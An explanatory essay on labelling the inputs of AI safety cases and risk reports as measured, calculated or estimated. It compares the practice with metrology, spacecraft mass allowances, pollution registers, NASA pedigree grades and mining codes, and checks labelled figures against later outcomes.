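# Marking inputs as estimated, calculated or measured in AI safety cases and risk assessments

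## What the three labels mean and what they leave out

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries adopted it after disasters of their own. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued for using it on the most capable AI models. A risk report is a related but less structured document in which an AI developer sets out its evidence about its models' dangers and its judgement of the risk that remains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to publishing one every three to six months.

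Safety cases and risk assessments both rely on inputs, which are the figures and graded judgements that the developer uses to reach a conclusion. Some inputs come from tests, some from calculations and some from people's judgement. A provenance label marks an input as measured, calculated or estimated accordingly. Some engineering standards require these labels. Anthropic's policy lists what a risk report must contain, including evaluation results, safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk for each threat, but the list doesn't include how each figure was obtained.

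Suppose a developer wants to show that a new chatbot will rarely help anyone mount a serious cyberattack. Staff send 1,000 dangerous requests to the filter that should block them, and 5 get through, which is 0.5%. A security expert guesses that 20 people a year will make a serious attempt. Somebody multiplies the two and gets 0.1 successful attempts a year, or one a decade, and the developer reports that the risk is low. On the page the three numbers look much the same. The labels separate them:

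- Measured: someone observed the quantity itself, under a stated procedure.
- Calculated: someone derived the value from other inputs, by a stated formula or model.
- Estimated: someone set the value by judgement, by analogy or from a generic figure, without observing the quantity or deriving it from its actual details.

So the 0.5% is measured, the 0.1 is calculated and the 20 is estimated.

The word "estimated" can mislead readers who come from statistics or from metrology, the science of measurement. The standard reference in metrology is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM), which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains. Its introductory part, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), uses "estimate" for any approximation of a true value and treats "measured value" as another name for it. In that sense all three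 numbers are estimates. As a provenance label, "estimated" has the narrower meaning given in the list.

The line between measured and calculated needs a rule too, since even 0.5% is the result of a division. A workable rule is to call a figure measured if the arithmetic only summarises observations of a single quantity, as an average or a percentage does, and calculated if a formula combines different quantities. Metrologists define measurement more broadly. The core text of the GUM, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), gives the example of the power a resistor gives off, worked out from voltage, resistance and temperature, and treats the answer as a measurement result. The stricter rule is more useful in a safety case because a formula adds assumptions. The 0.1 depends on each attacker trying once and on real requests resembling the test requests. It also depends on a guess, which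 readers can't tell from the label "calculated".

### Range, quality and source

The most common mistake in reading these labels is to assume they show how wide a value's range is, meaning the interval within which the value is said to lie with a stated probability. A measured value can have a wider range than an estimated one. Five failures in 1,000 trials give a measured failure rate with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%. The top of that range is six times the bottom because five failures are not many. By contrast, someone who guesses the height of an ordinary door will probably come within 5%.

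The label also doesn't show how well the work was done. If the staff had run their 1,000 requests through last month's filter by mistake, the 0.5% would still be a measured figure, but a useless one. A range would not help either, because JCGM notes that measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders in recording or analysing data. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models. All of these benchmarks produce measured scores, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some fields give a separate pedigree score for the quality of the process and sources behind a number, and it makes sense to keep that score apart from provenance.

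The labels also don't show who produced a figure. A developer's own count of filter failures is labelled measured, and an independent expert's guess is labelled estimated. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, welcomes risk reports but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That is a fair worry about incentives, and the remedy is outside checking.

### Could a range do the label's job?

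The GUM contains a serious argument that provenance labels are unnecessary. Its history begins in 1977, when the world's highest authority in metrology recognised that laboratories had no common way of stating uncertainty. A questionnaire went to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had answered by early 1979. Almost all of those wanted an agreed procedure, but they disagreed about which one. A working group then sorted the components of uncertainty by how people evaluate them. A Type A evaluation uses statistical analysis of a series of observations, while a Type B evaluation uses any other means, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook or experience.

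The GUM describes its division into two types as being for convenience of discussion only. Both types produce a probability distribution, which the user summarizes by its standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. In one of its examples, a machinist judges that a part is as likely as not to be between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. If the possible values follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.48 times half the width of that interval, so the machinist's judgment becomes a standard uncertainty of 0.06 mm. This value then goes through the same formulas as a statistic from repeated readings.

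The same can be done for the chatbot. The filter's failure rate gets a Type A evaluation: the standard uncertainty of a proportion p from n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), here √(0.005 × 0.995/1,000), or about 0.0022. Say the security expert adds that the number of serious attempts is as likely as not to be between 14 and 26. Half the width is 6, and 1.48 × 6 gives a standard uncertainty of about 8.9 attempts. For a product of two independent inputs, the GUM's rule for combining them is

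u² = (0.005 × 8.9)² + (20 × 0.0022)²

Each term comes to about 0.002, and u, the standard uncertainty of the 0.1, is about 0.06. The test and the guess contribute equally to u, and the calculation doesn't depend on which input was tested and which was guessed.

If a distribution captures everything that matters about an input, the label adds nothing. JCGM calls the probability distribution the most complete description of a result in terms of the information used. It also holds that a Type B evaluation, which relies on judgement, can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation, particularly when observations are few. The standard deviation from a Type A evaluation is itself uncertain by 24% with 10 observations and by 10% with 50. On this view, a developer should focus on giving honest ranges, and a reader who has them can ignore where they came from.

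There are reasons to hesitate over this argument. The 1980 recommendation on which the GUM rests treats the components alike in the arithmetic, but it also calls for a detailed report to list every component and the method behind it. The argument also holds only if the ranges are right. The security expert's interval belongs in the formula only if intervals like it contain the truth about half the time. A machinist checks such guesses with a gauge every day and learns from the misses, but the security expert may never find out how many attempts there were. Only evidence can show whether ranges based on judgement are as reliable as ranges based on data.

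Type B is also different from "estimated", because the GUM's types describe how someone arrived at the uncertainty, while a provenance label describes how someone arrived at the value. If a laboratory measures a weight and the user takes its uncertainty from the certificate, the value is measured and its uncertainty is Type B.

### Hard cases

Most of the trouble in practice comes from inputs that deserve one label for what someone observed and another for what the argument needs.

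A benchmark score is the standard example of a proxy, a quantity that someone measures in place of the one the argument is about. Bean and colleagues illustrate this with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. Only the metric is observed. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how far a score is evidence about the phenomenon, and just 53.4% of the benchmarks in the review came with any evidence of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) similarly criticizes researchers for often reporting benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities.

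Going from the score to a claim about what the model can do in the world takes two steps, which need different labels. The US standards agency NIST, as ExecutiveGov reported, now separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. The first is measured, and the second is calculated if someone derives it from the first with a stated statistical model. The further step, from similar questions to what the model can do in the world, usually has no formula. It rests on the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation, in the terms of one influential account of validity described in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). Where those assumptions are somebody's judgement, the capability claim is estimated, even if the score is precise. The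 filter test has the same weakness, because staff wrote the 1,000 requests and attackers may write different ones.

With a staff survey the split is cleaner. If 3 of 20 engineers think a model could replace a junior colleague, then 15% is a measured share of opinions. As evidence of what the model can do, it is an estimate that twenty people made at once. The distinction matters in practice, since Anthropic rested one capability judgement primarily on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models.)

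Which of the three labels fits a score assigned by another AI model? Such scoring is now ordinary practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) describes automated evaluations as ones where software, often a language model, grades the responses. The trade site The Next Web reported an example in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After finding that some traffic had bypassed its filters, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected chats for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

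The 1,197 is a measured count of flags and a model's estimate of the number of dangerous transcripts. Reading flagged transcripts exposes false alarms, but finding misses would require reading unflagged ones. A grading model's output is an opinion until someone checks the model against known answers on the same kind of material, much as an instrument is calibrated. After such a check, it is reasonable to call the output measured, provided the range accounts for the grader's error rate. Bean and colleagues ran a small check of this kind on a language model they used to screen articles for their review. They compared its choices with human labels on 50 articles, and it scored 84% on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses.

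The last hard case is a figure copied from another report. It should keep its original label, because copying doesn't change how the value was obtained. Metrology handles this well because its values are well documented. In one of the GUM's examples, a certificate gives the uncertainty of a steel kilogram as 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", so the user can divide by three to get the standard uncertainty. AI reports seldom come with certificates, and a guess that passes through two or three documents can end up looking like data because it has gained a citation. A copied figure must also still describe the same thing if it is to keep its label. A failure rate measured on last year's model is only an estimate when applied by analogy to this year's.

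### Two kinds of overconfidence

People hope that provenance labels will reduce overconfidence, which means stating a figure or conclusion more firmly than its accuracy warrants. For example, a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time is overconfident. A single miss isn't enough to show this, because even good 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. Overconfidence in ranges can only be detected over many figures whose true values eventually become known.

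A conclusion can be overconfident even if it is true and every figure behind it is sound. The argument may leave out a route to harm, or rely on a proxy that does not hold in the real world. METR's (2026) original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives an example. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, but only because of further evidence that appeared after the model's release; it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. One of its objections was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Labels would have been of limited help with that objection, because nobody can label a missing input.

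There is pressure towards this second kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", the engineers' term for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what the organisation already wanted to do. An author under that pressure can label every input correctly and still conclude that the risk is low.

Either the author or the reader may be overconfident. Whoever wrote the chatbot case might be too sure of the figure of 20 attempts and give too narrow a range. Or the author might express suitable doubt, but a hurried executive might remember only "one a decade". A label could help the author, who may reconsider a number after having to write "estimated" beside it, or the reader, who may trust the number less after seeing the word. Evidence of one effect is not evidence of the other. Labels could also make readers more overconfident,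 because "measured" is a reassuring word. A reader who sees it next to a benchmark score and misses the step from score to capability may be surer of the capability than if there had been no label.

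## What engineering standards require

How much a label restrains people depends largely on what they have to do after writing it, and engineering standards differ more on this than on the wording. Spacecraft designers must add a mass allowance to a part if its mass is labelled "estimated". Pollution regulators only collect the label along with the figure. NASA analysts grade the inputs to computer models from 0 to 4 and show the grades to decision-makers. The Australasian code for mining reports forbids companies from counting one class of figure towards their reserves. Heavier consequences give authors more reason to pick a flattering label, which makes it more important that somebody checks the labels.

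### An allowance: spacecraft mass

A rocket can lift only so much, and spacecraft tend to get heavier during development as engineers thicken brackets and add cables, and as suppliers' parts turn out heavier than advertised. The sum of the current component masses is therefore usually too low. Engineers correct for this by adding a growth allowance, a percentage of each component's current mass, to cover the increase they expect before it is built.

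The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1811* (1991) defined an item's predicted mass as its current mass plus a growth allowance. The current mass came from the latest baseline design and could be estimated, calculated or measured. The allowance depended on how far design and fabrication had progressed. It could also cover changes outside the contract, but engineers could base that part only on past programmes, and the customer could tell them to leave it out.

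A later American standard is S-120, from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA). Its current edition is AIAA's *Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2015). The Air Force replaced MIL-STD-1811 with a version of it, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018). Engineers who had studied the mass histories of past programmes recommended, in NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020), that the agency require S-120 in its procurement too. Beech (2013), in *Mass Properties for Space Systems Standards Development*, described how a reviewer can check compliance, preferably from a single sheet. The sheet shows the trend in current and predicted mass, the changes that might still happen, and the maturity of the mass by category: estimated, calculated or actual. ("Actual"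 is the mass engineers' word for measured.)

The international counterpart is ISO 22010. Its committee draft, ISO's *Space systems — Mass properties control* (2003), ties the labels to the state of the design documents. A mass is estimated if it comes from preliminary data, such as sketches or calculations from layout drawings. It is calculated if it comes from released drawings or controlled computer models, and measured if somebody has weighed the part or a nearly identical one. These definitions don't quite match the provenance labels of the same names. A bracket's mass worked out by formula from a layout drawing still counts as estimated, because the drawing may change. A mass taken from a nearly identical part counts as measured, though strictly the value comes from an analogy.

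The draft's table of allowances is more careful. It breaks the three labels into a longer scale, on which hardware from another programme gets a small allowance instead of none. These are the figures for three kinds of hardware:

| Basis of the mass | Structure | Batteries | Wire harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary sketches (estimated) | 18–25% | 20–25% | 25–100% |
| Layout, or major modification of existing hardware | 10–20% | 10–20% | 15–45% |
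| Pre-release drawings, or minor modification | 4–15% | 5–15% | 10–25% |
| Released drawings (calculated) | 2–6% | 3–7% | 3–10% |
| Existing hardware (actual mass from another programme) | 1–3% | 1–3% | 1–5% |
| Measured flight hardware | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ISO compiled the percentages from several sets of historical data and intended them as a fallback. Contractors are supposed to derive their own from past projects, but a contractor with few past projects can use the average of each range. Equipment that the customer supplies also gets zero percent, whether or not it has been weighed, presumably because the customer is responsible for its growth.

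Take a small satellite with three parts. Engineers have calculated the mass of the structure from released drawings, but they have only sketches for the battery and the wiring. With the middle of each range as the allowance, the sum looks like this:

| Part | Label | Current mass | Allowance | Predicted mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Calculated | 100 kg | 4% = 4 kg | 104 kg |
| Battery | Estimated | 40 kg | 22.5% = 9 kg | 49 kg |
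| Wiring | Estimated | 20 kg | 62.5% = 12.5 kg | 32.5 kg |
| Total | | 160 kg | 25.5 kg | 185.5 kg |

The battery then arrives and weighs 43 kg, so its label changes to measured and its allowance drops to zero. The current total rises to 163 kg, but the total allowance falls to 16.5 kg, so the predicted total falls from 185.5 to 179.5 kg. The battery was 3 kg over its estimate, but the team had set aside 9 kg for it, so the prediction would have risen only if the battery had weighed more than 49 kg.

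This gives a manager who has little spare mass a reason to replace estimates with measurements, starting with the parts that have the largest allowances. As the design matures, parts move down the table and the total allowance shrinks. In ISO's example programme, engineers start cutting mass by month 5, the allowance is falling steadily by month 13, and by month 24 they have measured masses and the current and predicted totals converge. Engineers also have to measure in enough detail to correct the calculated values for parts they don't test, so weighing some parts improves the figures for the others.

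The scheme depends on the percentages. The three parts of the example need a total allowance of 15 kg at the low ends of the ranges and 36 kg at the high ends, and most of the difference comes from the wiring. The published percentages may also be too small, since MacKenzie and Burgess (2016), in *Satellite Mass Growth*, found that real hardware had mostly gained more mass than the 2006 edition of S-120 allowed for.

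The Space and Missile Systems Center warns contractors not to confuse allowances with uncertainty ranges. Allowances are never negative and are added directly, so allowances of 4, 9 and 12.5 kg total 25.5 kg. Uncertainties run in both directions and partly cancel, so engineers can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, as in the GUM's formula. If three masses were each uncertain by 3 kg either way, their total would be uncertain by √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5 kg, rather than the 9 kg that direct addition would give.

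Growth allowances bear on the argument that a good range makes the label unnecessary. The GUM assumes that users have corrected a result for known systematic effects before they state its uncertainty. A growth allowance is such a correction, and engineers can look it up only if they know whether the mass is estimated, calculated or measured. The label is informative because masses at that stage of design have tended to be wrong in a particular direction. To correct estimates in the same way, an AI developer would first need a record of how similar estimates had turned out.

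A team near its mass limit may be tempted to call a part calculated while its drawings are still changing. Reviewers can check the evidence for the label and the total allowance. The Aerospace Corporation's *Mass Properties*, a task list for people who oversee space contractors, has them verify that maturity assessments support the allowances at key milestones, from the start of work to shipment. The Space and Missile Systems Center gives an example table of healthy total allowances: more than 15% of current mass when work begins, 12% at the preliminary design review, 7% at the critical design review and 3% once the drawings are released. A lower figure changes the grade from green to yellow or red, seemingly because an early design with little allowance is probably less finished than its labels suggest.

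The check is crude because the rating can worsen as the team learns more. The example satellite starts with an allowance of 15.9%, which would be green at the preliminary design review. Weighing the battery cuts the allowance to 10.1%, which is yellow.

### A disclosure: pollution registers

*Regulation (EC) No 166/2006* (2006), which set up the European Pollutant Release and Transfer Register, requires operators of large industrial sites in the European Union to report how much of each listed pollutant they release in a year, once the amount passes a threshold. They must indicate whether each amount was measured, calculated or estimated, but an estimated tonne counts the same as a measured one. Operators must also report the method behind a measured or calculated figure. They don't have to do so for an estimate, although estimates need the most explanation. They only have to keep a description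 of their methods on file for five years.

The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) requires a description of every estimation method. Its *Measurement types and methodologies used by operators to produce releases* also defines the three codes. M (measured) covers direct monitoring at the site, including spot checks, and the arithmetic that turns concentrations and flow rates into an annual total. C (calculated) covers releases that the operator works out from activity data, such as fuel use, with emission factors or a mass balance. E (estimated) covers best assumptions and expert guesses that are not based on a public reference or recognised method.

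An emission factor is the amount of pollutant that a given activity typically produces. A plant that burns 2,000 tonnes of fuel and applies a published factor of 3 kg per tonne reports 6,000 kg under code C. The operator may have weighed the fuel, but the factor may be an average from other plants, and the label "calculated" doesn't show this. In the chatbot example, the calculated 0.1 likewise doesn't show that it depends on the expert's guess of 20 attacks.

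Many releases have more than one source, but the total gets only one letter. SEPA tells operators to use the letter for the method that accounts for the largest amount. In its example, one stack releases a measured 100 kg a year and another a calculated 50 kg, so the operator reports 150 kg as measured, although a third of it was calculated. The largest amount may also not be the most uncertain. Suppose that the 100 kg is right to within 5% and the 50 kg could be off by half. The calculated stack could be wrong by 25 kg and the measured one by only 5 kg, yet the label describes the measured one. Mass engineers avoid this problem by keeping the labels on the individual parts, which is also the safer model for a combined AI risk figure.

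The US Toxics Release Inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs, has finer codes. American officials treat every reported quantity as an estimate of some kind, and EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Basic Plus Data Files Documentation* (2024) accordingly lists an "estimate basis" among the data. The agency's reporting instructions define six codes, which line up with the European ones roughly as follows:

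| US code | Basis of the figure | Nearest European code |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | Continuous monitoring | M |
| M2 | Periodic or random monitoring | M |
| C | Mass balance: what enters a process less what leaves by other routes | C |
| E1 | Published emission factors | C |
| E2 | Emission factors specific to the site | C |
| O | Anything else, including engineering calculations and best engineering judgement | C or E |

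The registers' codes are easy to confuse because E stands for an emission factor in America and for estimation in Europe. The most useful refinement is the American split between E1, for industry-wide emission factors, and E2, for factors the plant worked out itself. If monitoring data are not specific to the chemical, the American instructions require the operator to use O instead of M. By that standard, a benchmark score for one skill could not make a claim about another skill "measured". The US rule on mixed totals is the same as Scotland's. In the instructions' example, a release that is 40% monitoring data, 30% mass balance and 30% emission factors gets a monitoring code for the whole amount.

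The EU is replacing its register under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1244* (2024). The first reports are due in 2028 and will cover 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on how to apply in practice definitions for sites* (2025). Operators must still state which of the three methods they used, but the new law also ranks the methods. Operators must measure unless measurement is impracticable, not viable or not the best source of information, in which case they may calculate. They may estimate only if neither of the other methods is practicable. The label therefore becomes evidence of whether the operator followed the rules, and member states must provide for fines. The new register also collects releases from each installation instead of the whole facility. That should leave fewer mixed totals, although the Commission expects little change at most sites, where the facility is a single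 installation.

The preamble to the new EU law describes measurement as the most accurate method. SEPA disagrees, saying that measurement, calculation and estimation form no hierarchy of data quality. It places more confidence in a measurement only if a trained technician used an accredited method and calibrated equipment. SEPA is surely right about any single figure. The EU's ranking makes more sense as an instruction about how much effort to make, because operators who are free to choose will often choose the cheapest method.

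### A grade: NASA's pedigree levels and NUSAP

If the method doesn't settle the quality of a figure, somebody has to grade the quality separately. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), also known as NASA-STD-7009B, has its origins in the agency's response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. It covers the computer models that inform the agency's decisions. Analysts have to assess several aspects of a model's results, including input pedigree, which is how well they can trace the input data to its source and how good the data is. There are five levels:

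- Level 4: analysts can trace all the inputs to the real system, and all are acceptable in accuracy, precision and uncertainty.
- Level 3: they can trace all the inputs to something sufficiently representative of the real system, and the significant ones are acceptable.
- Level 2: they can trace most of the inputs to formal documents, they know the process behind the significant ones, and they have at least estimated the uncertainty in all of them.
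- Level 1: they can trace some of the inputs to informal documents and know the sources of the significant ones, but may have no estimate of uncertainty.
- Level 0: the evidence is insufficient.

A set of inputs must meet every condition of a level to earn that grade. Suppose the chatbot's filter test is on file but the only record of the expert's guess is an email. Level 2 requires formal documents for most of the inputs, and only half have them, so the pair gets a 1. The weak input lowers the grade here, unlike under the mixed-total rule for pollution, where a large input can hide a weak one.

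The levels depend on record-keeping as much as on observation. If the developer had used a documented procedure to obtain the guess and a range for it, the pair could rise to level 2 without anyone learning more about attackers.

NASA sets no minimum level. Analysts must record the level and report it to decision makers, along with any gap between it and the threshold the programme chose. They must also describe the uncertainty of the results in numbers or words, or state clearly that they have no estimate. A manager may proceed with a level 1 result, but will have seen the level first. A companion NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

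NASA's grade covers a whole set of inputs, whereas the NUSAP notation grades each number. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, scholars of science and policy, designed the notation and described it in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. Its name comes from its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The spread is the range. The assessment is a judgement of how far to trust the range, such as a confidence level, and the pedigree scores the process that produced the number. In this notation, the expert's guess would read "20; serious attempts a year; plus or minus 6; even odds", followed by its pedigree scores.

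For research results, Funtowicz and Ravetz scored pedigree from 0 to 4 in four columns: theory, data, acceptance by peers and consensus among colleagues. The data column amounts to a set of provenance labels in order of merit. Experimental data gets 4, historical or field data 3, calculated data 2, an educated guess 1 and an uneducated guess 0. The other columns stop provenance from settling the matter alone. An experiment in a field with no agreed theory can score 4 for its data and next to nothing elsewhere. (Top marks for consensus go to a result that convinces "all but cranks".)

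Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues later adapted the scheme to environmental models and added a column for proxies, scored from 0 for a measure with no clear relation to the quantity to 4 for a direct measure. They also plotted each input's pedigree against its contribution to the uncertainty of the result, so reviewers could find inputs that are both weak and influential. The guess of 20 attacks would stand out on such a plot because it contributes as much to the uncertainty of the chatbot's risk figure as the filter test does and has a far worse pedigree.

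Pedigree scores are themselves judgements, usually from a small panel. They are also ranks, so a 4 is not twice as good as a 2, and users who average the columns treat the scores as more exact than they are.

### A prohibition: the JORC Code

Mining companies have a financial motive to overstate their deposits to investors. The Joint Ore Reserves Committee (JORC) Code governs how companies listed in Australia and New Zealand report those deposits. Its 2012 edition distinguishes resources, which have reasonable prospects of eventual extraction, from reserves, the part a company could mine economically. Geologists sort resources by confidence into inferred, indicated and measured. An inferred resource rests on limited sampling, enough to imply that the ore continues between sampling points but not enough to verify it.

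The code forbids companies to convert an inferred resource into a reserve. Suppose a deposit holds 10 million tonnes of measured, 20 million of indicated and 30 million of inferred resource. At most 30 million tonnes can become reserves, however rich the inferred half is. The company may publish the total of 60 million only if it also gives the figure for each class, a stricter rule than the one for mixed pollution totals. It may use inferred tonnes in an early study of whether a mine is worth pursuing if it includes a cautionary statement.

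The code states that further exploration could be expected to upgrade most inferred resources, so counting them as zero discards information and is almost certainly too low. A discount based on past upgrades would be more accurate on average, and mass engineers do roughly this with their allowances. But a discount works only if the people who supply the figures don't inflate them to compensate, and mining companies would have a strong incentive to do so. Under the ban, a company can increase its reserves from inferred ground only by drilling more holes.

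The code also calls an ore tonnage "measured" when the evidence is good enough to support detailed mine planning, even though geologists calculate the tonnage by interpolating between measured samples from drill holes. Someone who knew the word from a pollution register would think the tonnage more certain than it is. An AI safety case could mislead readers in the same way if it used "measured" for any claim with strong support.

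Sorting a deposit into classes takes judgement, and the code makes an individual, called the Competent Person, responsible for it. This person must belong to a recognised professional body and have at least five years' relevant experience. The company must name them in its report and get their written consent before publishing. The Competent Person may be a company employee, but the report must disclose this, and their professional body can suspend or expel them.

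## How labelled figures turned out

An engineer who adds a 30% growth allowance to the mass of a part labelled "estimated" is predicting that the part will gain about that much, and eventually somebody weighs it. Nobody checks most labelled figures this way, but researchers have compared predictions with outcomes for spacecraft masses, methane emissions and thousands of scientific measurements. Estimated masses were usually too low, often by more than the allowance. Measured values fell outside their stated ranges far too often.

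### Spacecraft parts

MacKenzie and Burgess made the most direct test of the allowances, using 21 contracts for American reconnaissance and military satellites from 1980 onwards. For 668 components, they compared the mass at contract award, before any allowance, with the mass at first launch. They also compared the mass growth of entirely new components with the allowance for "estimated" parts in the 2006 edition of AIAA's standard. Follow-on contracts went to a single supplier without competition, while competed contracts went to the winning bidder.

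| Component | AIAA allowance | Growth, follow-on | Growth, demonstration | Growth, competed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics under 5 kg | 30% | 36% | 40% | 69% |
| Electronics, 5–15 kg | 25% | 23% | 26% | 43% |
| Electronics over 15 kg | 20% | 20% | 22% | 36% |
| Structures and mechanisms | 25% | 46% | 51% | 89% |
| Thermal control | 25% | 29% | 51% | 75% |
| Batteries | 25% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
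| Solar arrays | 30% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Wire harnesses | 60% | 43% | 47% | 82% |
| Propulsion | 25% | 38% | 43% | 73% |

On follow-on contracts the allowance was about right for the heavier electronics and too generous for wiring. On competed contracts it was too small in every row, and growth was more than double the allowance in six of the nine. (Batteries, solar arrays and harnesses have identical growth figures, presumably because the numbers come from a statistical model and not from separate averages.)

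The table overstates the standard's error. Observed growth includes mass that customers added by changing or refining their requirements, which the allowance does not cover. MacKenzie and Burgess consider AIAA's "allowable mass" a closer equivalent because it includes a further margin for the whole satellite, which the guidelines set at 15%. As a crude correction, adding 15 percentage points to every allowance would cover the growth in seven of the nine rows for follow-on contracts, but in none of the rows for competed contracts.

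The study's exclusions work in the opposite direction. MacKenzie and Burgess began with 1,218 components and dropped 550, including 245 that did not appear in both the first and the final design. A part that nobody thought of at contract award has no label and no allowance, but it still adds to the mass the rocket has to lift.

The gap between follow-on and competed contracts is more worrying than the shortfall. A new 3 kg electronics box gets the same label and the same 30% allowance on either type of contract, yet the mass of such boxes grew by 36% on follow-on contracts and 69% on competed ones. MacKenzie and Burgess suggest that follow-on contractors knew the hardware better and had less reason to win work with an unrealistically light design. If so, part of the error in an estimate depends on what the estimator stands to gain, which a provenance label doesn't show. An AI developer judging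 whether its own model is safe enough to release is more like the competing bidders, because it stands to gain from a favourable estimate.

Descriptions that sounded reassuring also proved unreliable. At contract award, engineers planned to reuse 181 components with no new design. They modified most of them, and most of the modified components gained weight. A mass carried over from an earlier satellite may have been a good measurement of the earlier part but wrong for the modified one.

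None of this makes the maturity of a mass useless information. Plumer and Elliott (2013), in *Probabilistic Mass Growth Uncertainties*, followed 46 NASA instruments and worked out how much mass each still had to gain at three points in its development:

| Stage | Average growth still to come | Middle half of instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 38% | 3% to 59% |
| Preliminary design review | 14% | −1% to 27% |
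| Critical design review | 6% | 0% to 11% |

These stages are project milestones rather than labels, but masses generally move from estimated towards measured as a project passes through them. If an engineer ignored maturity and added 20% at every stage, the average prediction would be too low by 18 percentage points at the concept stage and too high by 14 at the critical design review. An allowance that varies with maturity can remove both errors if someone has kept the data needed to set it.

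A fixed percentage allowance can't do much about the variation between parts. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) found that ten NASA missions gained 43% in mass on average, against a customary reserve of 30%. Communications equipment gained only 6%, while instruments gained 67%. Thermal control gained 60% on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 11% to a gain of 220%, so even the correct average would have been badly wrong for some missions.

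Freaner and colleagues also describe a cost calculation that went wrong because of its estimated inputs. STEREO is a NASA mission with two spacecraft that observe the Sun. The 1997 concept put each satellite at 211 kg with fuel, but each weighed 630 kg at launch. Analysts ran the early and final designs through the same cost-estimating methods. With the final design, the methods accurately predicted the actual cost of $551 million. With the early design, they produced a probability curve so much lower that it never crossed the curve for the final design.

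Wider input ranges would have given a more realistic forecast. A cost model based on a somewhat later STEREO design gave a 19% chance that the mission would cost more than it eventually did when the model used the traditional range for mass, from 10% below the current figure to 30% above it. The chance rose to 42% with ranges taken from the ten missions. However, STEREO was one of those missions, so the test favours the new ranges.

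Historical data don't help if engineers keep using the old percentages. MacKenzie and Burgess urged government and industry to consider re-evaluating AIAA's standard. *Preliminary Framework for Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation* (Charoenboonvivat, 2025) reports that NASA's current reference design for a nuclear power system on the Moon or Mars uses a 20% allowance. It also cites an earlier finding that 30% of past programmes exceeded even a recommended 32.5% allowance for growth and margin combined. Charoenboonvivat's alternative converts scores for technological readiness and difficulty into expected growth, which raises the predicted mass of one design from 7,502 to 8,825 kg. However, the conversion rule is an assumption, and changing one assumed parameter moves the standard deviation of the total mass from 82 to 540 kg but barely changes the average.

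By 2020, engineers at NASA had begun to define a shared database of mass histories, with monthly or quarterly figures and, where available, the maturity of the design. With enough of these histories, someone could test the labels directly instead of using milestones as a proxy.

### Methane from oil and gas

A national pollution total is hard to check because nobody can weigh a country's emissions directly. EPA compiles the US greenhouse gas inventory from emission factors for individual kinds of equipment, so the total counts as calculated. For 2015, the inventory put methane emissions from the oil and gas supply chain at 8.1 million tonnes. Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply*, arrived at 13 million for the same year, about 60% more. The two 95% ranges did not overlap, since EPA's ended at about 10 million tonnes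 and the other began at about 12 million.

Alvarez and colleagues relied mainly on measurements of whole facilities, taken from downwind with little or no warning to the operators, and scaled them up to a national estimate. They compared this method with airborne estimates for nine production areas. The two differed by 11% on average, which was within their uncertainty.

Out-of-date emission factors don't account for the gap. When Alvarez and colleagues put recent measurements of individual components into an inventory like EPA's, total emissions from production stayed within about 10% of the agency's figure. They think inventories miss emissions from malfunctions. In an earlier aerial infrared survey of about 8,000 production sites, roughly 4% had large visible plumes, and 90% of the sightings came from the hatches and vents of storage tanks. The survey detected no emissions from pneumatic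 controllers or equipment leaks, the two largest sources in EPA's inventory.

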